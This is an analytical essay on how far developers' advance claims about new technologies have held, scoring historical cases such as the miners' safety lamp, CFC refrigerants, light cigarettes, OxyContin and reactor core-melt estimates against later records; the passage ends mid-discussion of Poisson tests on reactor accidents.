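# How reliable are developers' advance claims about the safety and benefits of new technologies

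## What a developer's advance claim is and how to score one

People who build or sell a new technology usually have to describe its effects before anyone can measure them. A reactor designer estimates how often the core will melt, a drug company projects how many heart attacks its pill will prevent, and a car maker advertises a driver-assistance system as safer than a human driver. An advance claim is a statement of this kind, made before wide use, about how safe or beneficial a technology will be. Economists and policy analysts call such claims "ex ante" and the outcomes measured once use has begun "ex post". Retrospective assessment compares the two.

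The comparison matters because governments, buyers and neighbours have to decide about a technology when the developer's claim is most of the evidence they have. The developer usually knows the product best and gains the most if others believe in it. An outsider judging how far to trust a new claim can start from the base rate, which is the share of comparable past claims that held. Calculating that share requires a rule for scoring each claim.

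### What people claim, and who is claiming

Some developers claim in advance that an accident is very unlikely, giving either a number (one core melt per million years of reactor operation) or an absolute assurance ("perfectly safe"). One accident refutes an absolute assurance, but a number is much harder to test because a record without accidents is weak evidence for it. Suppose a designer claims one accident per million years of operation and the true rate is one per ten thousand years. A fleet with a thousand years of combined operation would still have about a 90% chance of no accidents (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90), even though the true rate is a hundred times the claimed rate.

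Scoring a claim that a technology is "safer than what it replaces" requires accident rates for both, but people rarely use the old and new technologies in the same places. If drivers switch on an assistance system only on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, its crash rate will look good beside the rate for all roads even if the system prevents no crashes.

A projected benefit is a quantity of lives, fuel or money saved. Savings cannot be measured directly, so the benefit is always the difference between a measured outcome and an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology.

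It also matters who made the claim. A developer may attach conditions that journalists, investors or customers leave out when they promote the product. A regulator who approves or recommends a product also makes a claim. Blaming developers for enthusiastic press coverage understates their reliability, and crediting them with conditions that no user heard overstates it. A claim's scope includes those conditions, along with the harms and users it covers. A claim can be literally true even if the technology causes severe damage outside that scope.

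### Technology assessment

Organised attempts to predict the effects of technologies began in the 1960s and 1970s. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives first used the term "technology assessment" in 1965, amid public alarm about chemical and industrial contamination, and Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. By then, according to the office's 1976 chapter *How Can the Impacts of New Medical Technologies Be Assessed*, about a hundred technology assessments existed. A comprehensive one took an average of 16 months and cost an average of $381,000. The chapter lists ten elements of a full assessment, including alternatives to the technology, the likely winners and losers, and outside events that might change the result.

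None of the ten is a return visit to see whether the forecast came true. The field was under ten years old, and the office's staff wrote that it was too early to know how useful the assessments had been. Retrospective assessment supplies that visit. It goes roughly like this:

1. Fix the wording and the date. Copy the exact sentence, with its speaker and its conditions, because paraphrases drift.
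2. Choose the outcome and the denominator, which is the quantity that divides the harm: tons, miles, flights, reactor-years.
3. Estimate the counterfactual. The usual candidates are the earlier trend, a place that went without the technology, or the older method carried on.
4. Set the time window. It has to be long enough for harm to appear and short enough that later inventions do not collect the credit.
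5. Give a verdict. A claim held if the outcome met it in full and fell short if the promised improvement came only in part. It reversed if the harm rose instead. Without comparable measurements the claim is untested and gets no verdict.

A careful scorer settles steps 2 to 4 before looking at the results, because each can be chosen to produce the answer one wants. In 1885, for example, accidents killed 169 French coal miners. The economic historians Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that the yearly toll had hardly changed by the turn of the century, though two-thirds more miners were at risk. Output meanwhile rose from 18 million tons to 33 million by 1903. A scorer could therefore correctly report that the toll was flat, that the risk to each miner fell by about 40%, or that deaths per ton fell by about 45%.

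### The miners' safety lamp

An old claim from coal mining also has just enough of a record to score. Coal seams give off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can ignite it. In May 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. The historian Frank James (2015) describes what followed in *Safety Underground*. In the summer of 1815 a local society for preventing such accidents turned to the celebrated chemist Humphry Davy, and by the end of the year he had found that a cylinder of fine wire gauze would make a lamp safe. Gas enters through the mesh and burns inside, but the metal absorbs so much heat that the gas outside does not ignite. John Hodgson, the rector whose parish had buried the Felling dead, took the lamp down Hebburn colliery on 9 January 1816, and it worked. George Stephenson, then a colliery engineer and later a railway builder, produced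 his own lamp in the same months.

Promises about the miners' safety lamp depended a good deal on who made them. Davy wrote to Hodgson that he could confine the flame "like a bird in a cage". According to *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain*, he used to say in later life that the lamp would save "the lives of thousands of poor labourers", "if my directions be only attended to". His directions concerned draughts. Soon after the invention, he and a party of mine owners and engineers had watched a strong jet of gas heat the gauze red-hot and the explosion pass through it, and he told them to shield the lamp wherever they met such a current.

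Stephenson attached no condition to his claim. In an 1817 pamphlet, written while he and Davy were disputing who had invented the lamp first, he said that a miner could carry his lamp "with perfect safety into the most explosive atmosphere" (quoted in Eric Edwards, *The Miners' Safety Lamp*). A correspondent in the *Cumberland Pacquet* went further in 1816, promising "absolute security to the miner" and an end to explosions in the local pits after a trial at Whitehaven. Customers were just as confident. John Buddle, the leading colliery manager of the north-east, hung the lamp in a mine, watched it glow red, and told those around him, "We have at last subdued this monster." One of the founders of the accident society thought the invention was reason enough to dissolve the society.

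The newspaper promise is the easiest to score. Over the next thirty years, firedamp explosions killed 137 people in the Whitehaven pits. The promise was at best only partly kept, and without a comparable count of deaths for the previous thirty years, nobody can rule out that the opposite happened.

The word "perfect" in Stephenson's claim was wrong, but his lamp had a good field record at one colliery. Samuel Smiles wrote in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that he knew of no accident from the lamp at Killingworth, Stephenson's own colliery, after it came into general use there. When gas burst out of the floor of a Barnsley pit in 1857, the Stephenson lamps went out along five hundred yards of workings, while the Davy lamps turned red-hot and burned men's hands. Smiles was an admiring biographer, but he also recorded that both lamps failed severe tests in front of a House of Commons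 committee in 1835.

Davy's claim that his lamp was safe depended on shielding it from currents of explosive gas. At the same hearings, a Dr Pereira called the lamp "decidedly unsafe" in such a current, as Davy himself had demonstrated to the mine owners. Yet some mining engineers first learned of the shield in that committee room, nearly twenty years later. Buddle, who did take care over the condition, told the committee that his pits used 1,000 to 1,500 of the lamps every day and that he had never known one to cause an explosion, "not even one solitary instance". An account in Shropshire Caving & Mining Club's *Old News items* appears to contradict him. In 1818 a boy hurrying back with a relit lamp fell on an iron rail and burst the gauze, and the explosion killed him. A dying man told Buddle how it had happened, and Buddle himself picked up the lamp. Perhaps he did not count broken lamps,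 in which case his statement was literally true but covered less than it seemed to.

There was no mines regulator in 1816. The nearest thing to a regulator's claim came from the 1835 committee, which had every known lamp tested in a London laboratory and found only one, by Upton and Roberts, in which gas did not explode. A group of citizens in South Shields later spent three years investigating mine accidents. The Spectator's 1843 review, *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal-Mines*, quotes their finding that no northern mine had adopted the lamp five years after the recommendation. The laboratory result was sound, as far as anyone knows, but the lamp was so delicate that it went out at walking pace, and it protected nobody.

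### Did the lamp save lives?

In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked whether the safety lamp had much lessened the accidents from explosions. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, Buddle thought that it had. But he also said that over 34 years, with the lamp in use for less than half of them, "the loss of life has been nearly about the same". He explained that owners were now working mines "which we could not have possibly worked without it". *Coal Mines Inspection*, a Victorian history, instead reports that he told the Lords the loss of life had been greater.

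The claim that deaths rose comes from the 1835 committee. According to the summary of its report in *Coal Mines Inspection*, the committee counted 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after, a 20% rise that it attributed to larger output, more extensive workings and the opening of more gassy seams.

These figures are unreliable. The committee conceded that it had "failed in obtaining accurate information" on lives lost, and many counties sent no returns. Its numbers are also inconsistent. The two eighteen-year totals add up to 985 deaths over 36 years, but elsewhere the committee estimated 954 deaths for the 25 years before 1835. That would leave about 31 deaths for the first eleven years, yet two explosions in 1805 killed 73 people. The counts must cover different sets of deaths. Coroners in the north-east also seldom held inquests on miners until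 about 1814 and often did afterwards, so more of the later deaths were recorded. With records this poor, a 20% rise in recorded deaths could easily occur without any rise in actual deaths.

Deaths per ton of coal fell after the lamp was introduced, although total deaths rose. James reports that deaths per million tons in the north-eastern coalfield rose steeply up to 1815, fell just as steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, apart from 1844, when an explosion at Haswell killed 95. Even the committee's figures suggest a fall. *Coal Mines Inspection* gives British output as ten million tons in 1800 and fifteen million in 1816, an average of about twelve million a year before the lamp. Since deaths rose by 20%, the rate fell if later output averaged more than about 14.5 million tons a year, a level the country had passed by 1816. This assumes that output in the districts that sent returns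 grew at the same rate as national output. The size of the fall is less clear, since the rate would have halved only if output had averaged about 29 million tons.

There are two reasons to discount the steepness of James's curve. One of the worst mining disasters of 1815 was a flood at Heaton colliery, which killed 75 or about 90 people, depending on the source in Northern Mine Research Society's *Heaton Colliery Inrush*. If the series counts all miners killed, as James's wording suggests, those deaths raise the peak from which the curve falls, though no lamp could have prevented them. People also look for a remedy after a run of disasters, and such runs tend to end even without one.

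Ventilation also improved over these years and deserves some of the credit. In 1813 Buddle thought about 7,000 cubic feet of air a minute was the useful limit. By 1829 he wanted 18,000 in one of his pits, and by 1835 Hetton colliery was moving 96,300. But the South Shields committee thought owners had relied on the lamp "beyond all reasonable bounds" and neglected ventilation, and some plainly had. At Wallsend in 1835, Buddle was passing 5,000 cubic feet a minute through workings that included a seam that could be worked only with the Davy lamp. An explosion there killed 102 men and boys that June, while the Commons committee was sitting.

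The score also depends on which outcomes are counted. Counting only explosions leaves out harm the lamp may have caused by giving so little light. The Engineer's *Lighting the way for mine safety* recounts that trade paper reporters who went down several pits in 1866 were "painfully struck" by the gloom and suspected that it indirectly caused many of the thousand or so mining deaths a year.

Here is Davy's promise that the lamp would save lives, scored five ways.

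| Deaths counted | Compared with | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded deaths, 1835 committee | the 18 years before the lamp | up 20% | reversed |
| All deaths, Buddle's reckoning | the years before the lamp | about the same | fell short |
| Deaths per ton in the north-east, James | the rate up to 1815 | steep fall | held |
| Deaths in seams already worked by candle | the same seams, still worked by candle | fewer, in Buddle's opinion | held |
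| Deaths in seams that only the lamp opened | those seams left shut | nearly all additional | reversed |

Deaths per ton is the right measure of how many lives were lost to produce coal, but a miner deciding whether to go underground needs deaths per person employed. The trend in that rate is missing. Buddle counted 8,491 people working underground on the Tyne in 1829, but a count for a single date doesn't show a trend.

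The last two rows disagree because they compare the lamp with different alternatives, and each comparison fits some real pits. The owners of Walker colliery abandoned it in 1811 and reopened it with the lamp in 1818, so the fair comparison there is a closed mine. At Felling and Killingworth, men were already working in gas before the lamp existed, so the fair comparison is the candle or the steel mill, a hand-cranked wheel that threw sparks off a flint and was also unsafe. Separating the two groups would take a count of deaths by seam, split by whether the seam was open before 1816, which none of these witnesses offered.

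The fairest verdict on Davy's promise for the years up to 1835 is probably "fell short." The lamp very likely reduced deaths per ton of coal, but the yearly toll did not fall. That reduction alone does not support his figure of "thousands" of lives saved. The committee's count for the years before the lamp averages about 25 deaths a year. That is certainly too low, but at that rate even a lamp that prevented every death would have taken forty years to save a thousand lives. It could have saved thousands sooner only if, without it, miners would have taken candles into the gassy seams and died there in far greater numbers than before. The steep rise in deaths before 1815 makes that conceivable, but Buddle, who ran the mines, told the Lords that without the lamp those mines would not have existed.

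## Histories of single technologies

Nobody recorded the number of miners underground for long enough to settle the argument about the safety lamp. The records for American railways are better. From the late 1880s the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated the railways, collected yearly figures for employees, deaths and injuries, and sorted the casualties by cause. Researchers can therefore check safety claims against the rate of deaths and injuries per employee.

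### Railway couplers and air brakes

In the 1880s, American brakemen joined freight cars by standing between them as they rolled together and guiding an iron link into its socket. To slow the train, they ran along the roofs and turned a hand brake on each car. Better equipment already existed, but most freight cars lacked it. Eli Janney had patented a coupler in 1873 that locked on impact, and George Westinghouse had been selling compressed-air brakes since about 1870. In December 1889 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that railwaymen faced a danger "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act "to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads", which required couplers that workers could operate without stepping between the cars.

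By the commission's figures, coupling cars killed about 430 railway employees and injured about 11,000 in the year to June 1893. In the year to June 1900, when the conversion to automatic couplers was almost complete, it killed about 280 and injured about 5,200, although the railways employed a sixth more people. Per employee, deaths fell by a little over 40% and injuries by about 60%. Coupling became safer, as promised, but the remaining deaths show that the stricter promise, that nobody would need to go between the cars, was not fully met.

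The claims about the brakes are harder to judge. The act required only enough braked cars in each train for the driver to control its speed, so brakemen kept climbing onto the roofs for years. Companies also used the better brakes to run longer, heavier trains, much as coal owners had used the lamp to open gassier seams. Deaths of railway employees from all causes were about 3.1 per thousand in 1893, 2.5 in 1900 and 2.7 in 1907.

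Congress made this promise about equipment that had been in service for twenty years, so it was much easier to get right than an inventor's forecast for something new.

### Chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants

Household refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison people in their sleep. In April 1930 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, showed the American Chemical Society a replacement, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that he said was neither toxic nor flammable. To demonstrate this, he inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it.

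He was right on both counts, at least for normal use in refrigerators. The known deaths came from inhalant abuse. In 1970 the pathologist Millard Bass counted 110 young Americans who had died suddenly after sniffing solvents or aerosol sprays, and many of the sprays used CFCs as the propellant.

The developers' claim did not cover the damage CFCs caused. Almost nothing near the ground reacts with a CFC, so the molecules last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the chlorine would take an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), give it up to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), and then start again, so that one chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic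 station had dropped by roughly a third. Governments agreed to cut CFC production two years later.

Midgley could not have checked whether CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the layer in 1930, the same year as Midgley's candle demonstration, and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in the open air until the late 1950s. Midgley's claim held, but CFCs still thinned the ozone layer, because the chemical stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere. Anyone tallying whether claims held would therefore have to score CFCs the same as the couplers.

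In 1975 Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, advertised that it would stop producing them if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone loss. It announced a phase-out in March 1988. The Antarctic measurements were three years old by then, but a large international review of the data had come out only that month, so whether Du Pont acted promptly depends on which evidence counts as reputable.

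### Filter and "light" cigarettes

In 1952 the Lorillard company launched Kent cigarettes with a new filter, which it advertised as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". The filter contained asbestos until 1956.

The idea that low-tar cigarettes were safer had official support. In 1966 the US Public Health Service stated that the lower the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke, "the less harmful would be the effect". The next year the Federal Trade Commission began testing brands on a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Companies printed the readings in their advertisements and in the 1970s created "light" brands based on them. They seldom had to write that light cigarettes were safer, because smokers inferred it from the readings.

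The tar in the average American cigarette, as measured by a smoking machine, fell from about 38 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the 1990s. Makers lowered the readings partly by piercing tiny holes in the filter, through which the machine drew in clean air along with the smoke. Smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers, and they puffed harder and more often until they got the nicotine they were used to.

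In 2004, Jeffrey Harris and colleagues published a study that had followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years from 1982. Smokers of unfiltered, high-tar cigarettes died of lung cancer more often than smokers of ordinary filter cigarettes (44% more often among men). The researchers found no difference among smokers of ordinary, light and ultra-light brands. Filters therefore reduced the risk, though by far less than Lorillard had advertised, and light cigarettes brought no measurable further reduction.

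There is a case that light cigarettes increased harm, contrary to their makers' claims. In the 1960s, male smokers died of lung cancer at about 12 times the rate of men who had never smoked, and by the 1980s at about 24 times. But the later smokers had also smoked cigarettes for more of their lives, which could account for much of the rise. Some smokers also switched to light cigarettes when they would otherwise have quit, and for them light cigarettes were worse than quitting.

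### OxyContin, twice

OxyContin, a tablet that releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours, went on sale in 1996. On its first label, dated December 1995, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, wrote that delayed absorption, as provided by the tablets, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", without stating who believed this. The company also wrote that addiction caused by legitimate pain treatment was "very rare". On the same label, it compared the drug's potential for abuse to morphine's and warned in capital letters that breaking, chewing or crushing a tablet could release a potentially toxic dose all at once.

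The trials described on the label covered 713 patients and compared the tablet's pain relief and side effects with those of ordinary oxycodone or a placebo. They were good evidence that the tablet relieved pain. But the patients in a trial swallow their tablets on schedule, so their results can't be used to predict what people who crush them will do.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved the drug, was among those who believed the sentence. Jenkins (2002) explained why to a Senate committee in *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D.* The agency's officials expected that slow release would prevent an immediate "rush" and so give people less reason to abuse the drug. They relied partly on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which had sold for years without significant reports of abuse. Looking at a similar drug was reasonable, but a single drug is a very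 small reference class. The officials knew that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, but according to Jenkins, neither they nor anyone else suggested that crushing would become widespread.

In July 2001 Purdue and the FDA added a boxed warning, the strongest kind, to OxyContin's label. The comparison with morphine, which had been near the end of the 1995 text, now opened the *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert*. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction and paid about $600 million. Despite the promise of reduced abuse, OxyContin became one of the most widely abused opioids in the country. Addiction had been described as "very rare", but Kevin Vowles and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2015 and put the rate among chronic-pain patients on opioids at 8 to 12%. The FDA eventually required follow-up studies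 of long-term patients, and its advisers discussed the findings in May 2025, 29 years after the original label, according to the minutes from the FDA (2025).

Purdue's second claim concerned the tablet. In 2002 Jenkins described a plan to add a drug that would block oxycodone if someone crushed the tablet, though this would also give patients who took it as directed a substance they did not need. The version Purdue introduced in 2010 was instead hard to break, crush or dissolve, and the company stopped shipping the old one that August. In April 2013 the FDA approved a label with the statement that the new properties "are expected to make abuse by injection difficult" and to reduce snorting (FDA 2013). The label included no similar statement about people who swallow too many tablets.

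The claim held within that scope. In the national drug survey, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. In 2020, the FDA's outside advisers reviewed the follow-up studies the agency had required and voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had "meaningfully reduced" snorting and injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. Most of them did not think it had reduced opioid abuse or overdose overall, The Hospitalist (2020) reported.

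Cicero and Ellis, who survey people in addiction treatment, later asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that group (nearly a quarter of the whole sample) had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs.

A survey of 153 people in treatment cannot explain a national trend, and heroin deaths had begun to rise slowly in 2007, before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) addressed both problems by comparing states. The new tablet reached every state at the same time but had a larger effect where more people had been misusing the old one. Before 2010, heroin deaths had the same level and trend in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. From the year after the change, they rose faster in the high-misuse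 states. Each percentage point of misuse that the new tablet removed came with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolating nationally, the economists attributed as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the reformulation. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise, which counts against other opioid policies as the cause. The result also held when they excluded Florida, where police had been closing "pill mills" at the time. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the extra heroin deaths cancelled out the gains. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Evans, Lieber and Power, who measured exposure by oxycodone supply instead, also reported roughly one additional heroin death for every opioid death avoided.

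Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, reran the comparison with deaths up to 2017. Deaths involving fentanyl and cocaine had also risen disproportionately in the more exposed states, and those states' total overdose rate had risen. They attribute this to displaced users, who gave illegal dealers a bigger market and led them to expand and innovate. The harder tablet prevented one kind of misuse but may have increased deaths among street drug users in general.

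The longer estimate is open to question, because seven years leave room for other causes and fentanyl did not reach all regions at once. FDA reviewers were more cautious in 2020, finding it "unclear" whether the reformulation had reduced overdoses or benefited public health on balance, as quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills. The narrow claim, about injecting and snorting, held. The hope behind it, that fewer people would die, rates as "fell short" on data to 2013 and probably "reversed" on data to 2017.

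### How the collections chose their cases

The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The introduction to the second volume (2013) describes the first, published in 2001, as a history of selected hazards examining whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The first volume drew twelve lessons for decision-makers. Its fourteen cases, listed in Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*, include asbestos, benzene, PCBs, mad cow disease, collapsing fish stocks and CFCs. The second volume added others, among them leaded petrol, the contraceptive pill, nuclear accidents and mobile phones.

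In every case in the 2001 volume, somebody gave a warning and nobody took preventive action. The agency's chapter template would have made it hard to write about any other kind of case. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), each author had to say when the first plausible early warning came and what society did with it. An author writing about the Janney coupler would have had no warning to report.

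In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered predictions made from 1876 onwards about the telephone's effects and compared them with what happened. He selected forecasts by subject and date, so his sample could include both accurate and inaccurate ones. One accurate forecast was Alexander Graham Bell's 1878 letter to investors, which described wires running from houses and shops to a central office that could connect any two of them. Pool mainly wanted to know which forecasting methods had worked, and his sample is much better for that purpose than the agency's. It is still biased, because he chose a technology that succeeded. The forecasts he collected also concern social effects more than safety.

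A list of claims fixed before the outcomes are known is better evidence than the history of a single technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a hundred forecasts of inventions for the rest of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that fewer than half had come true when others scored the list. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Nobody seems to have compiled and scored a similar list of safety claims.

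### Why a collection of failures has no base rate in it

Selection bias of this kind is easy to put into a formula. Let *f* be the share of all safety claims that failed. Suppose a failed claim has a chance *s* of entering the collection and a claim that held has a chance *t*. Then

failures ÷ successes in the collection = [*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)] × (*s* ÷ *t*).

In the 2001 volume *t* was zero, so it contains only failures whatever *f* is. The fourteen chapters would read the same whether one claim in a hundred had failed or ninety.

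A mixed collection is useful only to someone who knows *s* ÷ *t*, which is how many times as likely a failure was to be included as a success. Suppose 80% of the cases are failures, so failures outnumber successes 4 to 1. If failures were 20 times as likely to be included, the true odds of failure are 4 ÷ 20, or a failure rate of about 17%. If they were only 5 times as likely, the rate is about 44%. Nobody has measured this ratio for books about technology, but it must be large, because cigarettes and OxyContin have been written about extensively, while historians have paid little attention to the many products that did roughly what their developers promised.

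These histories are still useful because they show how a claim can go wrong, such as when a test machine doesn't smoke the way people do or when nobody expects people to crush a tablet. A careful buyer can look for the same problems in the next product. But ten more such histories would not change *f*.

### The record of warnings

A similar question applies to people who predict harm. While preparing its 2001 volume, the European agency invited industry to submit cases in which governments had taken precautions that proved unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a handful of authors, mainly critics of regulation.

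They counted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The cases they listed fall into the following groups.

| How they classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
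| Harmless only on too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign and a 1971 American decision to plant extra maize against a blight that came back much weaker than feared. The swine flu campaign was the costliest. The US government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

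Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their sample supports part of that conclusion quite well. People who thought regulators were raising false alarms had chosen the cases, so false alarms should be overrepresented, yet almost a third of the cases were real risks.

The figure of four is not a full count of false warnings about technologies. Two of the four, influenza and maize blight, are not technologies, and the first condition excludes wrong warnings that no regulator acted on. One example is the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, for which large studies have found no evidence. The eleven alarms that no regulator acted on were not all false, because one concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. Counting all eleven as false would make 15 of 43 settled cases false (35%), compared with 4 of 32 (12.5%)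 under the paper's definition. The 32 unsettled cases could raise or lower the share. Some have probably been settled since. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization, for example, found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

Warnings were also judged more leniently than developers' claims usually are. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But the American assessment that found this damage also found that most forests were not known to have suffered. A warning that acid rain would ruin forests in general did not meet the standard used for developers' claims.

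There is very little evidence beyond these 88 cases. People who dismiss fears about AI often say that every new technology, including trains and electricity, had people predicting doom, but nobody appears to have compiled a dataset to test this. It would need to record each exact prediction and its date, the mechanism proposed, whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and what people did in response. The exact prediction matters because some fears were much milder than predictions of catastrophe, such as Victorian doctors' worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad. The response matters because a warning that people heed tends to look false afterwards. Programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, and because little went wrong, the warnings are now often cited as a foolish panic. A warning of human extinction could never be scored as correct,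 because no one would survive to score it.

The records of promises and warnings are therefore both too selective to yield a percentage. Together, they can refute any rule containing "always" or "never". The critics' own lists include 28 counterexamples to the idea that scares about new products never come to anything, and the railway coupler is a counterexample to the idea that developers' safety claims always fail. The records also show that a promise and a warning about the same product can both be correct. Midgley's refrigerant was as harmless in the kitchen as he said, but it contributed to the destruction of the ozone layer. That destruction is number 29 on Hansen and Tickner's list because a 1994 book presented it as a false alarm, seven years after governments had agreed to cut production of the refrigerant.

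## Calculated accident risks against the accident record

Midgley, Purdue and the lamp makers mostly made their promises in words. Builders of reactors, spacecraft and airliners also have to give numbers, because regulators ask how often fatal failures will happen. They cannot wait for enough accidents to measure the rate, so they calculate it in advance. Years later, anyone can compare the calculated rate with the accident record.

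### Calculating the chance of an accident that has never happened

Probabilistic risk assessment starts with parts that fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, such as pumps, valves and switches. Analysts list the initiating events that could start an accident at a plant, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. From each one they draw an event tree, which follows events forward through the safety systems that should respond. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it. They multiply the probabilities when two things must both fail and add them when either failure is enough, which is very nearly right when both probabilities are small.

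A reactor's cooling system might have two pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the pumps are the only defence, the core overheats once in 10 million reactor-years. But if both pumps draw power from one electrical panel, which fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to 1/10,000 + 1/1,000, or 11 in 10,000, and the accident becomes eleven times as frequent. A third pump on the same panel would hardly help, because it would lose power too.

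The physicist Suvrat Raju gives an early example of calculating accident risk by multiplying failure probabilities in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure in its reactors at one in a million per year, because it expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in a hundred years.

He also shows how one common cause changes such a calculation. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be 13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9, or about 1 in 100 billion. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site and left one generator working. If a wave that size comes even once in a thousand years, it is nearly a hundred million times as likely in a given year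 as 12 independent failures. The plant's owner, Tepco, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not acted on the result when the tsunami struck.

Analysts try to include common causes in their calculations. The risk assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, documented in over 10,000 pages, covers more than 200 initiating events, including 26 earthquake scenarios, three kinds of aircraft crash and a solar storm. It also covers 350 groups of parts that might fail together. But Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that nobody can prove such a list is complete. They report that the US regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

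### Reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large calculation of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Across a hundred American reactors, that meant about one melt every 200 years. Outside reviewers said the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. Within four years the commission announced that it did not "regard as reliable" the study's figures for overall risk.

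Later estimates of accident rates are much lower. Raju reports that the French company Areva claimed a rate of 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and that Westinghouse claimed 5 for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator claimed 1 for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity".

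Raju compared these claims with the record of accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel at commercial reactors. He counted eight up to the end of 2012, in 15,247 reactor-years: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979, though his table gives 1977), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three reactors at Fukushima. That is one per 1,900 reactor-years, about ten times the rate calculated in 1975.

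Eight is a small number, so bad luck might explain part of the gap. The Poisson distribution shows how much. It applies to rare, independent events that happen at a steady average rate. If the expected number is *μ*, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* ÷ *k*!. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76, so

P(8 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.76) × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76²/2! + … + 0.76⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0000014,

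or about 1 in 700,000.

One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they were not independent. Counting them as one event leaves six events, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. Raju calls this count incorrect because each of the three reactors also contributed its operating years to the denominator. He is right if the aim is to estimate an average rate per reactor, but six is the fairer count for a Poisson test, which assumes that events are independent.

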